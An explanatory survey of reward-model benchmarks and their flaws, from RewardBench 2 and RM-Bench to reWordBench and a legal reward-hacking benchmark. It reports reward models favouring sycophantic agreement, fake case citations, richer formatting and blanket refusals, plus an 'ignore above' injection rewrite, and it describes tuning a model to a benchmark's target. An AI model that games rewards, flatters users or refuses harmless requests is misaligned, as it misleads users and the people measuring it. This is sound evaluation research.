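For **Factuality**, models answered each question twice, once normally and once with an instruction to include subtle errors. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate. The researchers combined one accurate answer with three inaccurate ones and asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of the four was most accurate. They discarded the roughly 30% of sets where Claude disagreed with GPT-4o. Reward models had more trouble spotting errors that models made without being asked than errors made on request, but using only the unrequested errors would have left too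 few sets.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had therefore picked the labelled answer in every remaining set. But it scored only 73.3 on Factuality when the researchers tested it as an ordinary judge, and GPT-4o scored 56.8. The likely reason is that the researchers asked only about accuracy in the check, but asked for the best answer or a general rating in the test, so a judge may choose a fuller or better-written answer that contains an error. A low score can mean that a judge gave accuracy too little weight, even if it could have found the error.

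For **Precise Instruction Following**, the researchers added a constraint to each prompt, such as "Answer without the letter u", and a small program checks whether each answer obeys it. All four answers come from the same model, because otherwise a set might contain a poor answer that obeys the constraint and an excellent one that doesn't, and it isn't obvious which is better. The researchers also dropped the constraints that damaged the answers most, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

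The **Math** prompts range from middle-school physics to college chemistry and calculus. Several models answered each prompt five times, and the most common result became the reference answer. A small Llama model then marked which answers matched it. The researchers checked every set by hand because the most common result can be wrong and automatic marking makes mistakes with units and rounding.

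The **Safety** prompts are adapted from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a chatbot should not simply carry out. GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric for each type of request, and some rubrics accept a partial refusal. Recent models mostly decline these requests correctly, so the researchers added a model with few safeguards and used system prompts to get other models to comply, which gave them enough bad answers. They left out four types of request where people disagree about the right behavior, such as subjective questions, and checked half of the sets by hand.

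In every Safety set in RewardBench 2, the chosen answer declines and the other three comply. A reward model that always preferred refusals would score nearly 100%, compared with about 66% on the first RewardBench. A high Safety score on RewardBench 2 is therefore weak evidence that a reward model can tell when a refusal is justified.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical model of test questions to search for bad labels. It lists six problematic sets in Safety, the fewest in any of its five domains. In one, the chosen answer refuses on copyright grounds to write a *Game of Thrones* script, and a rejected answer offers a short piece of fan fiction. The paper treats the label as a mistake because fan fiction is not a safety concern. In another, about the sauce on a Big Mac, it judges the answers it compared to be equally reasonable.

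For **Focus**, a language model slightly rewrites the user's prompt, and the rejected answers respond to the rewritten version. "Plan a vegetarian dinner for four" might become "Explain why people choose vegetarian dinners". The researchers verified that the method works but did not check every set, so a rejected answer may occasionally fit the original request well.

### Scoring equally good answers

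The researchers wrote the **Ties** prompts themselves, with help from AI models, and checked them by hand. One is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers. The score has two parts. The first is whether every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. The second compares two distances, which on the most natural reading of the paper are

spread = highest correct score − lowest correct score

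margin = lowest correct score − highest wrong score

The reward model passes the second part if the margin is larger than the spread. Here are invented scores from two reward models:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| red | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| green | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| indigo | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| brown (wrong) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| pink (wrong) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Spread | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Margin | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Result | passes both parts | fails on the margin |

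Both models rank every rainbow color above brown and pink, so they have the same ordinary accuracy. But under the Bradley–Terry formula, Model 2's scores give red a 98% chance of beating indigo and give indigo only a 73% chance of beating brown. A policy trained on those scores would gain more by switching from indigo to red than from brown to indigo, and might end up naming red every time.

Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten would not change the result, because the spread and the margin would grow by the same factor. The final score is a weighted mix of the two parts, but the paper does not give the weights. A judge that only names a winner produces no margins, so *VERA* scores Ties by simple selection. Its averages are therefore not comparable with the published ones.

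### The profile at launch, and scores since

These are some of the launch results, in percent:

| Model | Average | Factuality | Instructions | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (judge) | 77.2 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 81.1 | 90.9 | 86.7 | 83.4 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B (scalar) | 76.7 | 78.5 | 37.2 | 69.9 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 83.2 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (scalar) | 76.5 | 74.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 | 86.2 |
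| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (judge) | 75.4 | 73.3 | 54.4 | 75.0 | 90.3 | 92.1 | 67.2 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B (scalar) | 73.9 | 68.8 | 45.0 | 63.9 | 91.8 | 97.6 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4.1 (judge) | 72.3 | 82.9 | 39.7 | 65.2 | 87.3 | 73.4 | 85.4 |

The leading scalar models mostly scored above 90% on Safety but only about 40% on precise instructions, where random scores would get 25%. By the Plackett–Luce formula, picking the best of four answers 40% of the time corresponds to picking the better of two 67% of the time. With 160 prompts, the standard error is nearly four points, so most of the differences between scalar models on precise instructions could be chance. The lead that Gemini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have there is harder to attribute to chance. Using a language model as a judge doesn't guarantee a higher score, though, since GPT-4.1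 and Claude Opus 4 did no better than the scalar models.

The separate scores also helped the researchers work out what to train on. They started from the same eight-billion-parameter Tulu model and trained reward models on two sets of preference pairs, first separately and then together:

| Training pairs | Average | Factuality | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 63.5 | 74.3 | 81.1 | 71.3 |
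| Skywork | 66.7 | 62.9 | 88.0 | 93.7 |
| Both | 68.2 | 73.3 | 89.8 | 88.9 |

The Skywork pairs score slightly better on average, but the domain scores show that the two sets have complementary strengths, which is a reason to combine them. In mathematics, the choice of starting model mattered more. A reward model built on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 71.6%, while one built on a Llama model ten times its size reached 69.9%.

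The best RewardBench 2 scores have risen only slightly in the comparisons since its launch. *Diffusion Reward Models*, published by Wang and colleagues at the end of September 2026, lists 21 models. The highest score is 78.2, from the eight-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, slightly above the best score at launch. This may not be the record, because the list omits other models in the same Skywork family and includes no 2026 chatbot as a judge. According to *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, the family was trained on 26 million preference pairs. People verified some pairs, and language models used those to filter many more.

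Skywork's model also leads on every other benchmark in that list. QRM-Gemma-2-27B's results vary widely between benchmarks. It scores 76.7 on RewardBench 2 but gets only 53.4% of RMB's pairs right and matches 52.3% of PPE's votes, barely better than chance. A smaller model from the same developer does better on both RMB and PPE, so whoever tested the larger model may have run it incorrectly.

### Looking inside the reward model

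RewardBench 2 compares scores, so it can show that a reward model scores a wrong answer above a correct one, but not what information its internal state holds about that answer. *Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) introduces MRMBench, which tests whether six qualities can be read from that internal state: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

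The last layer of a scalar reward model multiplies the internal state, a long list of numbers h, by a set of weights w:

reward = h · w

MRMBench keeps the model fixed and discards w. In its place, the researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, with its own weights W for each quality:

probabilities of the labels = softmax(h · W)

Softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. Each probe trains on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled answers and then labels about 1,000 new ones. Its score is the share it gets right. The harmlessness labels come from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, and the other five from HelpSteer, which rates answers from 0 to 4. The Easy version merges these into two labels, such as harmful and harmless. The Hard version has three, with a middle label such as "minorly harmful".

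| Model | Easy, average | Hard, average | Hard, harmlessness | Hard, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 79.6 | 67.0 | 87.3 | 51.5 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 78.4 | 66.1 | 79.8 | 47.0 |
| QRM-LLaMA-3.1-8B-v2 | 77.9 | 64.5 | 81.7 | 49.3 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct (baseline) | 75.2 | 62.0 | 75.6 | 46.5 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 74.4 | 44.4 | 45.5 | 27.2 |

The paper's text gives GPM's Hard average as 64.5, but GPM's six scores average 67.0, and 64.5 is QRM's average. No model was best at everything. On the Hard version, GPM led on harmlessness and Eurus on helpfulness. Correctness was difficult for all of them, and the best model on it labelled only about half of the answers correctly.

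The Easy scores are probably less impressive than they look. Five of the 16 models score exactly 90.9 on complexity. RM-Gemma-2B and the unrelated UltraRM-13B have nearly the same six scores, although UltraRM's are in a different order, perhaps because of a misprint. The simplest explanation is that the probes for these models gave the most common label every time. If so, a probe that learned nothing would average about 74% on the Easy version, only five points below the best model. The researchers say they merged labels to balance the classes, which counts against this explanation, but they don't report a score for always guessing the most common label. The Hard version separates the models much better.

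A probe can also find information that the reward doesn't use. Suppose h has two numbers, one tracking correctness and the other length, and w gives them weights of 0 and 1. The reward then depends only on length, but a probe could still predict correctness perfectly from h. It also isn't clear that a high score for verbosity is good, since a reward model has to represent length before it can favor long answers.

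The researchers offer evidence that the scores matter in use. They trained ten reward models, from two base models and five amounts of data, and used each for PPO. For every quality, the probe's accuracy correlated above 0.8 with how often the resulting policy beat the starting model. But more training data could improve probe accuracy and the policies separately, so ten models that differ mainly in data can't show that one causes the other.

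They also used h to detect unfamiliar answers. For each quality, they grouped labelled answers by their h and found the center of each group. During PPO, they skipped any new answer that was far from every center because they assumed its reward was unreliable. GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy to the starting model in 62.5% of comparisons, against 57.4% for ordinary PPO and 54.3% when they skipped the same number of answers at random. Each figure comes from a single training run.

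### Whose preferences the labels record

Every benchmark so far gives each answer one label for all readers. That is reasonable for arithmetic, but if two people ask how to start painting, one may want a shopping list and the other encouragement. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can pick the answer that suits a particular person.

They took 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society from a dataset that records what each asker wanted from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers in each pair. For the chosen answer, it was given the asker's wishes and followed them, and for the rejected one it avoided them. Five annotators rated the answers from 1 to 5. Chosen answers averaged at least 4.84 for meeting the asker's wishes, and rejected ones averaged at most 1.49.

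The researchers say that the two answers differ only in this respect, but their ratings also show a smaller difference in general quality. In the society questions, for example, the chosen answers averaged 4.97 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30.

| Model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (judge) | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (judge) | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
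| InternLM2-7B-Reward (scalar) | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.1 (judge) | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% |
| GPO (trained for personalization) | 58.8% | 66.5% | 67.6% |

The reward models in this test were given the question and the answers but nothing about the person. Ma and colleagues read the results as a failure to personalize, but if two people ask the same question and want opposite things, no model can satisfy both without information about who is asking. The scores above 50% must come from preferences that most people share or from differences in general quality. The researchers left the profiles out because most reward models have never been trained on a user's history, and adding it made their judgments worse. The results therefore show how well general taste predicts individual taste. A fair test of personalization would need models that can use a profile.

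A profession can have its own preferences too. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,331 pairs of answers to legal questions in Chinese. The questions came from legal exams, existing benchmarks and the researchers' own task data, and about 30 models wrote the answers. Annotators with legal training wrote a rubric for each question, and a program or a language model scored the answers against it. The researchers paired answers with clearly different scores and kept a pair only if a human annotator agreed with the order. In a blind recheck of 5% of the pairs, people agreed with one another 84% of the time, excluding ties.

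The benchmark has five levels, from recalling a statute to drafting an indictment. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall accuracy, 86.9%. GPT-5.5 came third with 83.7%, scoring 93.0% on legal knowledge but only 73.0% on decisions such as predicting a sentence. The best models trained as reward models got about 78%. LegalOne-8B, a language model specialized in law, got 74.7%, slightly less than the general Qwen3-8B, so specializing in law did not make it better at judging legal answers.

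When GPT-5.2 was the judge, showing it a reference answer raised its accuracy from 80.5% to 88.7% overall, and from 78.9% to 93.9% on decisions. But on legal writing, where a good document can take many forms, a reference lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o and Kimi K2.5. As with BLEU, a reference helps most when good answers resemble one another.

### The dispute over general benchmarks

Gehrmann raises a more basic objection, which is that a reward model used in training has to score more than quality. Its scores also have to account for whether the chatbot should have refused or whether a joke was offensive, and that depends on the product and its company's rules. Two reward models built to different rules should give different scores to the same answer. Gehrmann concludes that such models are not comparable with one another, which casts doubt on the usefulness of a general benchmark.

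The label on the *Game of Thrones* refusal, for example, looks wrong for a general chatbot but might be right for an assistant run by a television studio. A reward model that followed the studio's rules would gain a point that a more permissive model would lose. Malik and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out the most disputed types of request, but no set of labels can suit every company's policy.

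The objection applies much less to the other domains. No company's policy changes whether an answer contains the letter u or whether a calculation is right. A developer can ignore the Safety score and still learn from the Math score. Nathan Lambert, one of the researchers behind RewardBench 2, argues in VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production* that users can look at the "dimensions that matter most to them" instead of a single score. The test also takes only about eight minutes for an eight-billion-parameter model, and its scores predict best-of-N results well.

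Eight models have scores on both RewardBench 2 and LegalRewardBench, which gives a rough check on how far a general score carries over to a specialist field:

| Model | RewardBench 2 | LegalRewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (scalar) | 78.2 | 78.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 (scalar) | 72.8 | 68.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (scalar) | 71.7 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (judge) | 77.2 | 78.5 |
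| GPT-4.1 (judge) | 72.3 | 79.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (judge) | 71.2 | 75.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 67.7 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4o (judge) | 64.9 | 74.6 |

The percentages are not comparable, because one test has four answers and the other has two, so the rankings are more informative. The three scalar models rank in the same order on both benchmarks, but the five judges do not. Gemini 2.5 Pro comes fourth among them on RewardBench 2 and first on legal questions, though part of that jump may come from a change in the model, since Malik and colleagues tested preview versions of both Gemini models. GPT-4o has the lowest RewardBench 2 score of all eight models but beats two of the scalar models on legal questions. For a legal product, RewardBench 2 would have been a fair guide to which scalar model to try first, but a poor one for choosing a judge or deciding whether to use a scalar model at all.

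The general score was even less useful for personal taste. InternLM2-7B-Reward scores only 53.4 on RewardBench 2, but it was the best scalar model on two of the three subjects in Personalized RewardBench.

Gehrmann wants to keep public tests. He calls for public standards on what counts as offensive or undesirable, and for developers to be open about the policy that a reward model is meant to enforce. If a company published its policy, outsiders could relabel the disputed Safety prompts to match it, then test the company's reward model on them.

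## Tests for being swayed by style, wording and false authority

Tests for bias towards style or false authority suit almost any reward model. Companies may disagree about when a chatbot should refuse, but hardly any want an answer to score higher because it has more headings or cites a court case that doesn't exist. These biases often start in the training data. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier research in which people chose the longer answer in 56 to 63% of the pairs in open preference datasets. In reward models trained on those pairs, this slight imbalance became a strong link between length and reward.

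The tests compare a reward model's scores before and after two kinds of edit, one that keeps an answer's content the same and one that makes it wrong. For example, suppose an answer says to boil an egg for about six minutes to get a runny yolk. Adding a heading and some bold text doesn't change the advice, so the score should barely move. Changing only "six" to "sixteen" would produce a hard yolk, so the score should fall. A reward model has to pass both checks, because one that gave every answer the same score would pass the first.

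### Right and wrong answers in three styles

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) combines the two checks. It has 1,327 prompts, each with a right and a wrong answer, and each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with markdown formatting.

GPT-4o wrote both answers to about four fifths of the prompts, so on those a reward model can't pick the right answer by recognizing which one came from a stronger chatbot. For the 129 chat prompts, the researchers had GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and people checked both versions. For mathematics (529 prompts) and code (228), they sampled several answers and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. The other 441 prompts concern safety. Some are harmful and should be refused, while others only sound alarming and should be answered, such as a question about killing an enemy in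 a video game. An uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answers. GPT-4o then removed the markdown to make the plain versions and summarized those to make the short ones.

A reward model can score a correct sentence and an incorrect one almost equally. One model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". With an added clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, the wrong sentence scored 4.66, higher than the correct one.

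Pairing every right answer with every wrong answer gives nine comparisons per prompt:

| | Wrong, short | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right, short** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Right, detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Right, markdown** | easy | easy | normal |

In the easy cells the right answer has the richer style, and in the hard cells the wrong answer does. Easy, normal and hard accuracy are each an average over three cells. A scorer that always chose the answer with the richer style would get 100% on easy and 0% on hard. On normal, where the two styles match, it would be right half the time by chance, so its overall average would be 50%, the same as for random scores.

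A simple model shows what a hard score below 50% means. Suppose being right adds a typical amount, called substance here, to an answer's score, and a richer style adds another amount, called style. The right answer's typical lead is then

easy: substance + style

normal: substance

hard: substance − style

The wrong answer wins most of the hard comparisons whenever style is larger than substance. The Bradley–Terry formula lets us estimate both amounts, because it converts an accuracy into a lead:

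lead = log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

Half the sum of the easy and hard leads is the part due to substance, and half their difference is the part due to style. The next table shows both, calculated from scores in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a newer family of reward models. Wang, Donoway and Murfet reprint the scores.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Substance | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
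| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 (2024) | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% | 0.88 | 1.20 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward (2024) | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B (2025) | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 1.21 | 1.02 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (2025) | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 1.64 | 0.79 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 2.67 | 0.81 |

The last two columns are rough because they treat all prompts alike, but the substance values predict every model's normal accuracy to within two points. The columns suggest that the rise in hard accuracy from 42.1% to 70.1% came mostly from better recognition of right answers, since substance rose by 0.76 while style fell by only 0.41. The best model in the table still gives a richer style about two thirds as much credit as the 2024 Skywork model did. An experimental version of the best model, trained on a larger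 set of preference pairs, reached 93.5% on hard.

In Liu and colleagues' 2024 results, 13 of the 20 best reward models scored below 50% on the hard comparisons, which means style misled them more often than not. The overall leader, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 46.6%, with only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. Safety prompts raise such averages a great deal, because a refusal differs so much from a set of harmful instructions that formatting hardly matters. A reward model that Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained on Skywork's 2024 preference pairs got 17.8% of the hard mathematics comparisons right, but 96.7% of those where the right answer was a refusal.

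The low mathematics and code scores are also the strongest evidence of a bias, because people have no good reason to prefer a program that fails its tests. The chat scores are weaker evidence. In that section, the short right answers average 40 tokens and the wrong ones with markdown average 489, and some people might reasonably prefer a full answer with one false detail to a single correct sentence.

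A high hard score isn't always a good sign either. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had the best hard score of the 20, 69.4%, but scored only 57.5% on easy. It apparently favored plain answers, which helps on hard and hurts on easy. A scorer that always chose the plainer answer would get 100% on hard regardless of which answers were correct, so the hard score should be interpreted together with the other two.

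Scores from different papers don't always match. InternLM2-20B-Reward gets 50.7% on hard in Liu and colleagues' paper and 62.8% in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a gap as large as many of the improvements later papers report. The rewriting also adds some uncertainty, because GPT-4o could have dropped the error when it shortened a wrong answer from about 400 tokens to 40. Liu and colleagues describe how people checked the original chat answers but don't report a separate check of the short versions.

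### Rewording the older benchmark

A reward model might also have learned the quirks of a particular benchmark. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *reWordBench* by rewriting the pairs from the first RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. If a model's choice changes, something other than quality must have influenced it.

The rewrites fall into three groups. Controlled rewrites use fixed templates, naturalistic ones imitate the noise in real text, and targeted ones apply only to code, mathematics or safety. These are some of them:

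| Rewrite | Group | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Add quotes | controlled | ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and the answers |
| Ignore above | controlled | the better answer appears before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it |
| Paraphrase | naturalistic | Llama 3 70B rewords the prompt and the answers |
| Back-transcription | naturalistic | software reads the text aloud and transcribes it again |
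| Typos | naturalistic | a neighboring key replaces one letter in 30% of words |
| Code comments | targeted | "# bad" follows each line of the working code, "# good" each line of the faulty code |
| Swap format | targeted | right and wrong mathematics answers exchange their layouts |

The last rewrite confirmed that RewardBench's mathematics pairs allow a shortcut, as its makers had thought possible. The right solution always puts the final result in a box, and the wrong one always puts it under the heading "# Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two layouts, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. A model that relied only on the layout would have fallen below 5%, so this one did use the mathematics, but the layout had inflated its score. Its accuracy without help from the layout would be roughly 88% if we separate the two influences as for RM-Bench. *Fast-Slow Thinking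 RM* (2026) describes the same flaw but still reports RewardBench scores because the benchmark is widely used.

Wu and colleagues tested seven scalar and three generative reward models, all among the best on RewardBench. Models of both kinds, small and large, lost accuracy on the rewrites, and some rewrites pushed models below chance. The scalar model with the highest original accuracy lost its lead on 18 of the 28 rewrites. A developer who chose a reward model by its RewardBench rank might therefore have chosen a different one if the same questions had been worded or formatted differently.

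Some rewrites are fairer tests than others. Boxing an answer or adding quotation marks to both answers can't change which is better. But another rewrite shifts every letter of the prompt 13 places along the alphabet, and if a model can't decode it, its errors show a failure to read the question rather than a bias. The check on some of the naturalistic rewrites is also loose. For random word deletion, for example, the new text's vector needed a similarity of at least 0.7 to the original's, so a sentence that had lost the word "not" could easily pass.

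As a remedy, they trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. For each answer, the training loss was

loss = (score − human rating)² + α · (score − score of the paraphrase)²

Suppose people rated an answer 4, and the model gives it 3.5 but gives its paraphrase 2.5. With α at 10, as in the paper, the loss is 0.25 + 10 = 10.25, nearly all of it from the difference between the model's two scores. If the paraphrase also scored 3.5, the loss would be 0.25.

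| RewardBench section | Ordinary training, original | Ordinary training, rewritten | With paraphrase term, original | With paraphrase term, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The paper emphasizes that the drop in accuracy from the original pairs to the rewritten ones shrank, by about half on Chat Hard. But slightly more than half of the Chat Hard improvement came from the new model doing worse on the original pairs. On Safety, the drop shrank even though the new model did worse on both versions. Accuracy on the rewritten pairs is a better measure, and it rose by three to four points in the three sections other than Safety. These gains are modest, but paraphrases were the only rewrites used in training, and the model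 also improved on other kinds.

The researchers also used both reward models to pick the best of 64 answers and to choose answers for further training. Llama 3 70B, acting as the judge, preferred the new model's results in up to 59% of comparisons. It had also written the paraphrases for training, so a human check would be useful. Later researchers have used reWordBench to compare other training methods, including the one in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025).

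### Padding, doubt and agreeing with the user

RM-Bench changes length and formatting together. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested several biases one at a time in five reward models: three from the Skywork-V2 family, one from Ai2, and an older one built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

To isolate the effect of length, Fein and colleagues collected three solutions to each of a set of school mathematics problems: a wrong one of about 184 words, a right one of about 171 and a padded version of the right one of about 477. A reward model should prefer the right solution equally often with or without padding. All five models showed a bias, but in different directions. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the right solution was short and much better when it was padded, so it was rewarding length. Several of the newer models more often preferred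 the wrong solution when the right one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far.

This is compatible with the RM-Bench results, where the Skywork-V2 models still favor the richer style, because the two tests use different kinds of length. A detailed answer to a general question may contain more information than a short one, while padding a finished calculation adds none. Calling a reward model "biased toward length" is therefore too simple, since the same model can reward length in one setting and penalize it in another.

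For expressions of doubt, the researchers compared "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". When a model can do the task, its scores should follow this order:

right and direct ≥ right and unsure ≥ wrong and unsure ≥ wrong and direct

All five models preferred a direct wrong answer to the same wrong answer with an expression of doubt. When only the right answer expressed doubt, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. In a related test, the researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each answer and checked whether the model preferred high confidence on the questions it could answer. The correlation between preferred confidence and correctness was at most 0.35. Training on such scores would give a policy little reward for expressing doubt when it is likely to be wrong.

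Sycophancy means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of the truth. Fein and colleagues measured one form of it by adding the user's suggested answer to the question. They used only questions where the reward model scored the right answer highest without a suggestion, so any later mistake came from the suggestion.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong user | Agrees with a right user |
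|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 (Ai2) | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

An ideal model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. Ai2's model almost never failed when the user was right, but it followed the user more than half the time when the user was wrong. Skywork's Llama model gets 86.5% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, which test resistance to formatting, yet a user's wrong suggestion still misled it in almost a third of cases.

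Scalar reward models aren't affected by the order of two answers, but these five favored options in certain positions when a question listed several, such as the last choice in a multiple-choice question.

Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases after training. They found the direction in a model's internal state that separated, for example, hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it before the model computed its reward. This worked for length, expressed uncertainty and position, and at worst lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. The gain was small in their mathematics test, where the solution picked from 64 candidates was correct 62.8% of the time, up from 62.1%. Sycophancy was harder to remove, because the changes that reduced agreement with wrong users also reduced agreement with right ones or did other harm.

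### Fake citations and missing caveats

False authority is especially dangerous in law, where a reader may act on an answer because it sounds professional. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) presents RewardHackBench, which applies the second check by damaging an answer while keeping its surface. The benchmark has 1,203 matched pairs in 13 patterns of failure. Eight patterns, with 784 pairs, concern law, policy and compliance. The other 419 pairs come from the Chat Hard section of the first RewardBench.

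Two attorneys admitted to the New York bar drafted or revised the legal questions and correct answers, starting from examples by language models and from existing legal benchmarks. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each correct answer to introduce one kind of flaw while keeping its length, structure and tone. Three US law students reviewed every pair under the attorneys' supervision. On average, the flawed legal answers had 1% more words than the correct ones, so a general preference for longer answers can't explain most of the results.

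In one example, a tenant asks about heating failures, mold and an eviction notice. The correct answer sets out the possible defenses and the steps to take. The flawed answer makes many of the same points but supports them with a made-up case, *Garcia v. Evergreen Props.* It also leaves out the advice to respond to the court on time and attend the hearings, though the tenant had asked about procedure. The reviewers tried to limit each pair to one flaw, but this one has at least two, so a reward model could score the correct answer higher because it is more complete, without giving any weight to the fake case.

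The researchers tested eight scalar reward models on 967 pairs, holding back the rest to develop a repair. Their average accuracy ran from 67.5% to 84.1%, but the range within single patterns was much wider:

| Flaw in the worse answer | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cites made-up cases | 33.9% | 98.4% |
| Leaves out part of a legal test | 45.7% | 78.6% |
| Reverses who has to prove the case | 87.1% | 100% |
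| Bends the reasoning toward the user's wishes | 51.4% | 98.6% |
| Replaces the answer with disclaimers | 64.3% | 98.6% |
| Drops caveats such as "likely" or "generally" | 21.4% | 77.1% |
| Answers a similar but different question | 44.8% | 90.3% |

GRM-Llama-3.2-3B scored lowest, preferring the correct answer in only 15 of 70 pairs when the wrong one had lost its caveats, although its overall average was 74.2%. These pairs are also the most closely matched in length in the legal part, because removing the caveats deletes only a few words. Among the pairs held back for the repair, 80 to 85% differed by five tokens or fewer. Pairs with made-up citations are less closely matched. The flawed answers were about 40 tokens longer, because language models split even a short citation into many tokens.

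The disclaimer and caveat results seem to reflect the same bias. The four models that did best when the flawed answer was full of disclaimers (93 to 99%) did worst when it lacked caveats (21 to 63%). The other four scored 64 to 83% on the disclaimer test and 71 to 77% on the caveat test. Some reward models may give cautious language lower scores regardless of context, which is right when a disclaimer has replaced the answer and wrong when the law is uncertain. Eight models are too few to settle this, but the pattern fits Fein and colleagues' finding that reward models give direct answers higher scores.

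Larger models were not always less prone to these flaws. The 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model averaged 79.9%, below two Skywork models, one with three billion parameters and the other with eight billion.

The proposed repair, HARVE, uses pairs of answers in which a reward model preferred the flawed one. It finds how the model's internal state differed between the two answers and removes that difference from the weights that turn the state into a reward. On the patterns chosen for repair, this raised the share of correct choices by an average of 21.1 percentage points without retraining the model.

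Results on sycophancy depend heavily on how the test presents it. On pairs of legal answers, where sycophancy appears as reasoning bent toward the user's wishes, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B preferred the correct answer 94.3% of the time. In Fein and colleagues' test, where it appears as a short wrong answer, the same model agreed with 43% of wrong suggestions. A good result on one test therefore shouldn't count as evidence about the other.

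### When the test becomes the target

Wang, Donoway and Murfet deliberately tuned a nine-billion-parameter reward model to RM-Bench. For each of about 74,500 training pairs, they estimated how increasing its weight would change the model's losses on the benchmark's easy, normal and hard comparisons. They then chose weights for the pairs that should make the model better on the hard comparisons and worse on the easy ones, and retrained it from scratch.

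| | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted training | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |

The tuning mostly removed the advantage of a richer style, as intended. Normal accuracy, where style can't help, fell slightly, so the hard score alone would wrongly suggest that the reward model had become much better at finding right answers, though the researchers report all the scores. As a side effect, easy accuracy fell by 44 points on harmless questions that sound alarming. In those comparisons the right answer is a full reply and the wrong one is a plainer refusal, so a model that has learned to score rich answers lower will tend to choose the refusal.

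The researchers traced much of this failure to a small group of training pairs. They then tried a finer target that treated the subjects separately. This raised hard accuracy by 10.2 points and the overall RM-Bench score by 1.7, but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points. RM-Bench supplied the target in both cases, so only a benchmark not used in the tuning can show whether the reward model improved in general.

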